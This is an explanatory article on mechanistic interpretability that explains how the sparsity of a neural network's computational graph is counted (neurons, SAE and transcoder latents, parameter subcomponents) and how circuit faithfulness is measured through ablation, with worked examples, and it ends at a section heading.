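# Measuring the sparsity of a neural network's computational graph and its trade-off with faithfulness

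## What a network's computational graph is, and what makes it sparse

A neural network's computational graph describes the network as a set of nodes connected by edges. A node is a unit of computation, such as a single neuron or a whole layer, and an edge is a direct influence of one node on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, look for sparse graphs, meaning ones with few nodes and few edges, because a person can follow only a short chain of causes. A graph is faithful to the extent that it matches the original network, and making it sparser usually makes it less faithful. Measuring either property requires several decisions, starting with what to count as a node.

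### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input by multiplying earlier activations by weights and applying simple nonlinear functions.

Most work on sparse graphs concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and two types of layer act on it. An attention layer moves information between positions using attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from it in proportion. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to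 each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

Attention and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream without overwriting it. The vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus all the layer outputs so far. This means a component in layer 2 can directly influence one in layer 20, so edges in the graph can skip layers.

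A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim accounts for the network's behaviour on some task or input. In the definition of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, its nodes may be pieces of the architecture or learned units of representation, and its edges stand for the flow of information between them. That leaves a great deal open. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew graphs of the same five language models at two grains. With attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, the models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes. With single MLP neurons as nodes they had between 229,376 and 350,208. A graph with n nodes and at most one edge per pair has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the smallest count in each range allows some 27,000 edges for the coarse graph and 26 billion for the fine one. (The true ceilings are a little lower, because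 nodes in the same layer do not feed each other.)

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) uses a still finer grain. It counts every nonzero weight as an edge and every point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream as a node. Under this rule, a neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry comes to three nodes and two edges, whereas Li and Subramani would count it as one node. Because counting rules differ in this way, circuit sizes from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

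### One layer, four graphs

Choosing the nodes means choosing a decomposition, which is a way of splitting the network's activations or weights into parts. Neurons are the obvious parts, but researchers have looked for others because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation for this is superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

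A hypothetical MLP layer reads three numbers from the residual stream, computes four neurons and writes three numbers back. It has 12 input weights and 12 output weights. If we treat the neurons and the numbers read and written as nodes, each weight is an edge.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to approximate an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Its encoder computes one number per direction, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those numbers. Researchers call each learned unit a latent, or a feature when they take it to stand for a concept. To draw the example layer with latents as nodes, one trains an SAE on the layer's three inputs and another on its three outputs. Each edge then runs from an input latent to an output latent and includes the computation of the four neurons, which are no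 longer nodes. A drawback, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, is that the strength of an edge changes from input to input because the signal passes through the neurons' nonlinear functions, so a measurement on one input does not describe the layer in general.

Their remedy is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active substitute for the MLP layer. An SAE learns to reconstruct its input, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents replace the neurons, and edges run from the latents of one layer's transcoder to those of a later layer's. Along the residual stream, the strength of an edge is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of the direction that latent writes and the direction the later latent reads. The activation varies with the input, while the dot product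 is fixed after training. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 1 to the later one.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single node can then replace a chain of near-identical latents in successive layers. This simplifies the graph, but its causal structure no longer matches that of the original model.

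Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called parameter subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the input vector and writes to one direction in the output vector. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and the training favours decompositions in which the network needs few subcomponents on any input. The method keeps the layer's nonlinear functions in place.

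In the counts below, we assume that two of the four neurons are nonzero on some input, and that each SAE, transcoder and weight matrix has two parts in use.

| Parts | Nodes | Nodes in use on the input | Possible edges | Edges between nodes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with numbers read and written | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| SAE latents, six on each side | 12 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Transcoder latents, eight here and eight in the next layer | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
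| Parameter subcomponents, five per matrix | 10 | 4 | 25 | 4 |

Three of the rows end in four edges, but each row has a different kind of edge. An SAE edge hides what the neurons compute, a transcoder edge belongs to a substitute layer that only approximates the real one, and a subcomponent edge passes through the real neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that without some limit on how much a node may contain, one could declare the whole model a single component and call the decomposition finished.

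### Why few active nodes are not enough

SAEs are trained to keep few latents active, but not to keep the connections between latents sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters with a comparison from programming. A reader can reason about a function with five arguments, but a function with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. An SAE for a model whose vectors have 1,000 entries may well have 32,000 latents.

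Suppose exactly k latents are active on each side of a layer. Each of the k output latents may depend on each of the k input latents, so there can be up to k × k edges. With k = 32, there are 64 active nodes and up to 1,024 edges. If each output latent depended on only five input latents, there would be 160 edges.

Across a whole model, the number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active CLT features per token position, yet their graph for a single short prompt can reach millions of edges. Twenty tokens with a hundred active features each make 2,000 nodes, which form almost two million pairs.

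In graph theory, a graph is usually called sparse if it has far fewer edges than the maximum possible (*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, 2026). For neural networks, the difficulty is choosing the maximum. If a layer has 32,000 input latents and 32,000 output latents, 1,024 edges are about one in a million of the roughly one billion possible pairs, but they may also be all the possible pairs between latents that are active on a given token. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the lower one has not shown that the layer's computation is simple.

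A circuit with few edges may still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they took roughly a researcher-day for each of three small circuits to check that it implemented an algorithm a person could follow.

### One input, one task or the whole model

Sparsity can be measured for a single input, a task, or the whole model. For a single input, the measure covers the nodes and edges the network uses on one prompt or at one token. For a task, it covers those used for a set of prompts that all exercise the same ability. For the whole model, it covers every part that matters on any input. Barez and colleagues divide circuits research similarly, into work that explains the answer to one query and work that looks for the parts behind a capability.

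The answers can differ widely for the same network. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues uses an average of about 205 subcomponents per token position, out of nearly 10,000 used somewhere. Gao and colleagues trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In one of these models, they found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The two neurons and two attention channels at its core have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 of those edges play no part in this task and may serve others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of nonzero weights in a whole transformer of this type.

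A task's graph can be large even when the graph for each input is small. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. For every prompt they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest estimated importance, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of the prompts. Under one of their two methods of estimating importance, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit when the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. Most of the neurons that matter on one prompt therefore do not matter on most others, and a list of all the neurons that matter on at least one prompt would be considerably longer than the list for any single prompt.

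The same caution applies to the function of five arguments. An output latent may depend on five input latents at each token, but those five can change from one token to the next, so it may depend on thousands over a large body of text.

### Ablation

To find out whether a network needs a node or an edge, researchers ablate it, which means replacing the value it carries, and observe how the output changes. Suppose a node has the value 4 on the input under study, averages 3 over a large dataset, and has the value 1 on another chosen input.

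Zero ablation sets the node to 0. This is the simplest choice, but *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be a highly unusual value for a node and may then act as a strong signal itself. Mean ablation sets the node to its mean value. Gao and colleagues do this, taking the mean over the text they trained the model on.

Counterfactual ablation sets the node to 1, its value on the other input. Researchers choose that input to resemble the original in form but differ in the information of interest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a much-studied case. The original prompt mentions John and Mary, then has John buying flowers for someone, and the model should supply "Mary". The altered prompt keeps the sentence but replaces the names with three unrelated ones. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes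 counterfactual ablation from resample ablation, which takes the value from a random input, though many authors use the terms loosely.

Mean and counterfactual ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Information that is constant across them, such as the grammar of the sentence about the flowers, stays in the network. A circuit that passes such a test therefore also relies on this constant information, which its node count doesn't include.

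The choice between ablating nodes and edges also matters. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Bushnaq and colleagues instead ablate pieces of the weights, wholly or in part, which changes the activations indirectly.

### Sparsity against faithfulness

If we don't need to preserve anything about the network, the sparsest graph is one with no edges, which explains nothing about the network.

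The complete network is at the other extreme, perfectly faithful to itself but no easier to understand. A sparsity figure therefore means little without a faithfulness figure, and comparing two methods requires both.

Suppose four methods each produce a graph for the same task, and each graph gets a score out of 100 for how much of the network's performance it preserves. Graph A has 10 edges and scores 60, B has 40 edges and scores 80, C has 50 edges and scores 75, and D has 200 edges and scores 95. B dominates C because it has fewer edges and a higher score. None of A, B and D dominates another, because the graphs with higher scores also have more edges. These three graphs form the Pareto frontier, the set of results for which no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

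A single method usually yields a series of points. Dunefsky and colleagues, for instance, train transcoders with a penalty on activity, and raising the penalty gives fewer active latents and a worse match to the original layer. The axes can also differ between papers. Gao and colleagues plot the size of a model's circuits against its loss in predicting text. Their frontier shows how much ability a model loses when most of its weights are zero, but it doesn't measure how well a graph matches an existing model.

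## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. For an SAE or a transcoder, they usually measure how well it reproduces the activations it replaces, or how much worse the network predicts text with the substitute in place. For a circuit, they usually measure how much of the network's score on a task remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The same graph can score well on one measure and poorly on another, and each measure depends on choices that papers do not always state.

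### Error in the activations

The most direct measure is mean squared error (MSE). If x is an original activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction, then

MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, and the average runs over many inputs. MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same relative error gives an MSE a hundred times larger. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this by dividing by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation, x̄:

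FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Suppose a single activation has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four inputs, and the reconstruction gives 1, 3, 5 and 5. The MSE is 4/4 = 1. The activation has a mean of 4 and a variance of 5, so the FVU is 1/5 = 0.2, which a paper might instead report as 80 per cent of variance explained.

Neither figure accounts for how later layers use the activations. An error in a direction that does not affect later layers counts as much as an equally large error in a direction they depend on. Researchers therefore also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and look at the network's predictions.

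### Error in the predictions

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. The downstream loss is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and the simplest measure of damage is its rise above the original loss. Many papers convert this into a percentage:

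loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

With losses of 3.0 (original), 3.3 (spliced) and 12.0 (ablated), the substitute recovers 8.7/9.0, or 97 per cent. The spliced model's loss is still 0.3 nats higher than the original's, which means that the probability it gives to the correct token is about a quarter lower on (geometric) average. The percentage is high in large part because the ablated loss is so high. A loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. If a less damaging ablation had produced a loss of 6.0, the same substitute would have recovered only 2.7/3.0, or 90 per cent.

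Cross-entropy also compares the predictions with the text and not with the original model. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token comes next. The loss is 0.69 in both cases, although the two models disagree about the other tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. With P for the original distribution and Q for the new one,

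KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

which is about 0.42 here. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

KL divergence is also used to find circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, a pruning algorithm that removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. They applied it to a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Their thresholds were all below 0.002, but many small changes add up, and the circuits they used to choose the thresholds had KL divergences between 0.24 and 0.50.

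### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness usually starts with a task score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit difference, as do many other papers. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "The parents", the logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

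Let m(M) be the average task score of the full model, m(C) the score when only the circuit is left intact, m(rest) the score when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the score when everything is ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit 3.3 and the rest of the model 1.2. Faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.80 and completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.20. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. (Attribution graphs have a different score with the same name, for which higher is better.)

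*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion with a measure called kill, the share of the score that ablating the circuit removes. Under the same ablation, kill equals 1 minus completeness, so it is 0.80 in the example. The paper's formulas use the empty-set symbol for the intact model, whereas Arora and colleagues use it for the fully ablated one.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if some of the ablated components were lowering the score. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that whether this is a good result depends on the purpose. Some researchers want the components that help the model do the task, so a higher score is better. Others want every component that affects the task, including those that work against the right answer, so a score of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. Mueller and colleagues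 consider both aims valid and replace the single term "faithfulness" with two summary scores, each computed over many circuit sizes.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour alone, and completeness tests whether the model needs the circuit to produce it. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. If a model has two separate routes to the same answer, a circuit containing one of them may have a faithfulness close to 1, but its completeness will also be close to 1, which is a failure, because the other route still works without the circuit. The circuit and the rest of the model can also both score badly. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that neither is then a self-sufficient set of edges.

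Tests that keep only the selected heads can rank sets of heads differently from tests that remove them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle low-resource languages, uses zero ablation to compare a circuit of attention heads with control sets. In a Llama model with about three billion parameters, a control set labelled "near-zero" retained the most accuracy on several languages when only the selected heads were kept, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that a high faithfulness score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

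Necessity tests also have a weakness, because a network may compensate for the damage. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, certain heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the flowers. When researchers ablate these main heads, backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the main heads had an effect of 0.14 on the task score, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so a ranking by individual effects puts the backups first. They then held sampled downstream components at their original values to prevent them from compensating. The main heads' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' effect was 0.60.

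Ablation may also do too much damage. If a circuit contains general-purpose components, removing it will disrupt many tasks, so a low completeness is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to one of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure specificity with a score they call net, which is the kill on the circuit's own task (capped at 1) minus the average kill on other tasks (with negative values counted as zero). A circuit with a kill of 0.80 on its own task, and 0.30 and 0.10 on two others, has a net score of 0.60.

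### Averages over prompts

Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two inputs, and the circuit scores 6 on one and 2 on the other. Both have a mean score of 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1, even though its score differs from the full model's by 2 on each input.

One remedy is to measure the distance on each input before averaging. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the average of |model score − circuit score| or of its square, so lower is better. The circuit above gets 2 on the first version and 4 on the second, while a perfect circuit would get 0 on both. But these numbers depend on the units of the task score, which makes them hard to compare between tasks.

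The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging over prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. Suppose the model scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.5, and the baseline is zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300, which average to 188 per cent. A prompt on which the model scores close to zero can dominate the second calculation.

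### How the ablation method changes the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested published circuits and listed six choices in any ablation experiment: the size of the components, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove the original signal or restore it to an altered prompt, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

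Miller and colleagues' main case was the GPT-2 circuit for the sentences about two people. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in 2023, reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. This percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting an ablated baseline. In the worked example above, it would be 3.3/4.0, or 83 per cent, instead of 80. Wang and colleagues ablated nodes by replacing their activations with means, and took account of token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one of these choices at a time.

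| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from an altered prompt instead of means | Lower (statistically significant only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

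Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

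The replacement value can change even the baseline, which is the model's accuracy when every component is replaced. In one test, a model had to name an athlete's sport out of three. With every component set to its mean, the model got about 33 per cent right, as it would by guessing. When the values came instead from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because those values supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

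A toy model shows most clearly why no single ablation is correct. The model is a small transformer compiled from a known program, and it reports what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge is not counted as part of the circuit. It is counted under zero ablation, which destroys the positions. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to fail on this model because researchers judged them by the edges needed under zero ablation, while the algorithms used or approximated replacement from other inputs. All three were perfect when judged by the edges needed under replacement. We think Miller and colleagues are right to infer that the ablation partly defines the task, and that a circuit cannot be called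 optimal for a set of prompts unless the ablation is also specified.

Later work has standardised some of these choices, but the results still depend on them. Mueller and colleagues fix the altered version of every prompt in their benchmark, so that all methods face the same task. For multiple-choice questions, some of their altered prompts change the answer letters or the order of the options. Wu and Barez instead keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They argue that changing the letters mostly reveals edges that match letters to options, whereas removing the question reveals edges that connect its content to the options. A researcher could therefore find two quite different circuits for the same question, each scoring well on its own test.

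The term "mean ablation" covers different tests. Miller and colleagues averaged over prompts built from the same sentence templates, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, which removes much more information. This difference probably explains why the two papers appear to conflict. Miller and colleagues found that values from altered prompts were a harsher test of the GPT-2 circuit than means. Gao and colleagues found that, in their models, using values from altered prompts made it much easier to get good scores and produced less complete circuits.

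Testing a circuit by its nodes instead of its edges can also either raise or lower its score. Many studies find a circuit as a set of edges but test it with every outgoing edge of its nodes included. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. In the GPT-2 case, the stricter edge test gave the higher score. No standard correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other, and it is safest to test a circuit in the form in which it was originally described.

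Some findings hold under every ablation tried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition, with 0 per cent accuracy on the shifted answers and 100 per cent on the ordinary ones. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and values specific to each prompt. An effect this large is easier to reproduce than the difference between 80 and 90 per cent faithfulness.

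All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, seek a guarantee instead. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. They call it patching-robust if the same holds for every set of replacement values that inputs in such a region can produce. They check both conditions with software that proves properties of neural networks. In their experiments on standard vision models from the verification literature, tiny perturbations were enough to break the faithfulness of circuits that other methods had found by sampling. These experiments do not show that such guarantees are practical for large language models.

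### Scores for a single prompt

The normalised score is even less reliable when the circuit is meant to explain the model's answer to a single prompt. Wu and Barez use the model's score on a corrupted version of the prompt as the baseline. Over a large set of prompts designed for one task, the model nearly always does better on the originals, so the denominator is well above zero, but on a single prompt it may be tiny or negative.

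Wu and Barez give three examples from a set of multiple-choice questions about marketing, which they asked a Llama model with about one billion parameters to answer. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Model, original | Model, corrupted | Circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Normalised deviation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
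| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Wu and Barez round the scores, so recomputing the last two columns gives slightly different values. On question 2, the model scores higher without the question than with it. Both the numerator and the denominator are therefore negative, so a circuit that scores below the model appears to exceed it.

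Their replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), counts the distance from the model's score in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min( |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1 )

NDF always lies between 0 and 1. With a model score of 4.0, a corrupted score of 0.5 and a circuit score of 3.3, NDF and normalised faithfulness are both 0.80. The two measures differ for the circuit that scored 6 and 2 where the model scored 4 and 4. With the same corrupted score, NDF is 1 − 2/3.5 = 0.43 on each input, so it averages 0.43, while normalised faithfulness averages 1.

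Wu and Barez also tested whether a circuit's NDF predicts how useful it is for reducing gender bias. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and found ten circuits for each. They then compared the effect of switching off the gender-related SAE features in the circuit with the highest NDF and, separately, in the one with the lowest. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. This is some evidence that NDF tracks how well a circuit locates the relevant computation, though only on one narrow task.

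Because NDF can't go below zero, it can give small and large errors the same score. The circuit for question 1 is off by 0.14 and the circuit for question 3 by 1.09, but both get 0. A useless circuit can also score above 0. On the harder multiple-choice sets, randomly chosen circuits had an average NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2, so that range is the sensible baseline there. The score is still very sensitive when the gap between the original and corrupted prompts is small, although it can no longer produce values such as 2.15.

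### Matching outputs and matching mechanism

Every measure so far compares activations, predictions or task scores, and none directly checks the steps in between. A table of memorised sums would get a perfect faithfulness score against an addition algorithm when tested on those sums, but it would be a poor description of how the algorithm works. Mechanistic faithfulness means matching both the network's output and how the network computes it. Wu and Barez raise the concern that SAEs and CLTs in particular may lack this, since these substitutes may compute the right values in a different way. Ablating parts of the original network avoids that problem, but a good score still doesn't establish what each part does.

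Two different graphs may also represent the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with only one group of words generally helped with the other groups too, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that checks the explanation along with the circuit. If a researcher claims that a node detects whether a number is even, the test replaces the node's activation with its value for a different even number. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Miller and colleagues note that the full version is often impractical because it treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their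 circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In their early experiments, even one of its conditions was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test.

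## Counting active components per input

L0 per token, the most common measure of a decomposition's sparsity, is the number of parts active at a token position, averaged over a large sample of text. If three tokens have 20, 30 and 40 active latents, their L0 is 30. L0 counts nodes but not the edges between them, and the meaning of "active" depends on the kind of decomposition.

### What makes a part active

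In an SAE, a latent is active if the encoder gives it a nonzero value. L0 is the number of active latents, which is also the number of directions that the decoder adds up. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), which replaces a single MLP layer, L0 is the number of terms that make up the layer's output. For CLTs, researchers usually count the active latents that read from a given layer, but that layer's output also includes contributions from latents in earlier layers, so the number of terms can be much larger than L0.

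Researchers can often set L0 in advance. BatchTopK, a rule that many recent transcoders use, keeps only the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With a target average of 32 activations per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps 131,072 activations, although one token may get 10 and another 60.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a parameter subcomponent, a piece of a weight matrix, as active if the network needs it to produce its final output. Counting nonzero activations would not work, because nearly every subcomponent would count as active on every token. A subcomponent's activation is the dot product of the layer's input with the direction the subcomponent reads, which is almost never exactly zero. A transcoder latent, by contrast, adds to L0 whenever its encoder gives it a nonzero value, even if it does not affect the prediction.

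### Causal importance

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) builds on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced. Both methods split the weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents.

The researchers train a second neural network alongside the subcomponents to predict how much each one matters at each token. This causal importance, g, lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the model needs all of it.

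To train these predictions, SPD and VPD multiply each subcomponent by a mask between g and 1 and measure the KL divergence between the original output and the masked output. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1. SPD draws the masks at random. VPD also uses masks that an optimiser chooses to increase the divergence as much as possible, which is a harder test of whether the decomposition matches the network's mechanism.

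Setting every g to 1 would satisfy this test trivially, because the masks could then never change anything. A minimality loss works against that:

minimality loss = average over tokens of (sum over subcomponents of gᵖ)

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Ten subcomponents with g = 0.1 add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the loss at the start and 10 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 4 at the end, while one subcomponent with g = 1 adds 1 throughout. By the end of training, the loss is therefore lower for one important subcomponent than for ten slightly important ones. If p fell to 0, every nonzero g would add exactly 1 and the loss would equal L0.

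### L0 and loss in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive after training, meaning that their average causal importance was above 10⁻⁶. The L0 of 205 is the total for the whole model, an average of 8.5 per matrix. The four layers contribute 44.6, 18.9, 49.5 and 92.0, in order.

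The percentage of subcomponents that are active is less stable than the count because it depends on which subcomponents the total includes. The 205 active subcomponents are 2.1 per cent of those alive, but 0.5 per cent of the original 38,912. In another experiment on the same decomposition, the researchers called a subcomponent alive if it was active at least once in a million tokens. Between 6,500 and 7,000 met that standard, which would make the active share about 3 per cent.

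The model's loss depends on which subcomponents stay on and how strongly.

| Masks | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each mask equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
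| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The L0 of 205 counts subcomponents with g above 0, so the corresponding loss is 2.94, a rise of 0.23 nats. The loss of 2.72 requires every subcomponent to be on, so it does not correspond to this L0.

The last column gives the percentage of the original model's training compute at which that model had the same loss. With 205 subcomponents per token, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure of this kind, an SAE with 16 million latents, for which the figure was 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about equally well.

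L0 also depends on the threshold for "active". Dropping every subcomponent with g between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, yet each of them adds as much to L0 as one with g = 1.

### Three ways to count the same parts

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with PLTs and CLTs as replacements for the model's MLP layers. They replaced all four layers at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. The transcoders used their usual training objective and BatchTopK with targets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents. Their dictionaries had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents.

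Active parts are not equivalent across these methods. A PLT latent affects one layer's output, while a CLT latent can affect several. VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices to reproduce one MLP layer, because the layer has a matrix on each side of its neurons. The researchers therefore used three counts: active parts per module (a layer for the transcoders, a matrix for VPD), active parts per MLP reconstruction, and total active parameters.

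Suppose three decompositions of a four-layer model have the same loss. The CLT has 10 active latents per layer, VPD has 12 active subcomponents per matrix, and the PLT has 20 active latents per layer. These counts are invented, but the matrix sizes come from the real model, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

| Method | Active per module | Active per MLP reconstruction | Total active parameters |
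|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 10 | 25 | 107,520 |
| VPD | 12 | 24 | 368,640 |
| PLT | 20 | 20 | 122,880 |

The CLT is the sparsest per module and the PLT the least sparse, but the order reverses when we count components per MLP reconstruction. The CLT has 10 active latents in each of four layers, and they write to their own layer and all later ones, so the four outputs have 10, 20, 30 and 40 terms, an average of 25. VPD uses 12 subcomponents in each of two matrices, 24 in total. The PLT uses 20 by either count.

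Counting parameters gives a third ranking, with the CLT first again and VPD now last by a wide margin. A PLT latent has one reading vector and one writing vector, each with 768 entries, so 80 active latents have 122,880 parameters. A CLT latent has a separate writing vector for each layer it affects, so it has between 1,536 and 3,840 parameters. Every VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 parameters.

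The choice of count does not explain VPD's lead, since VPD had the lowest loss for a given sparsity on all three counts in the real experiment. The parameter count is the most demanding for VPD. By the arithmetic above, VPD beats a PLT on that count only if it has less than a fifth as many active subcomponents per matrix as the PLT has active latents per layer.

### Transcoders trained on the model's output

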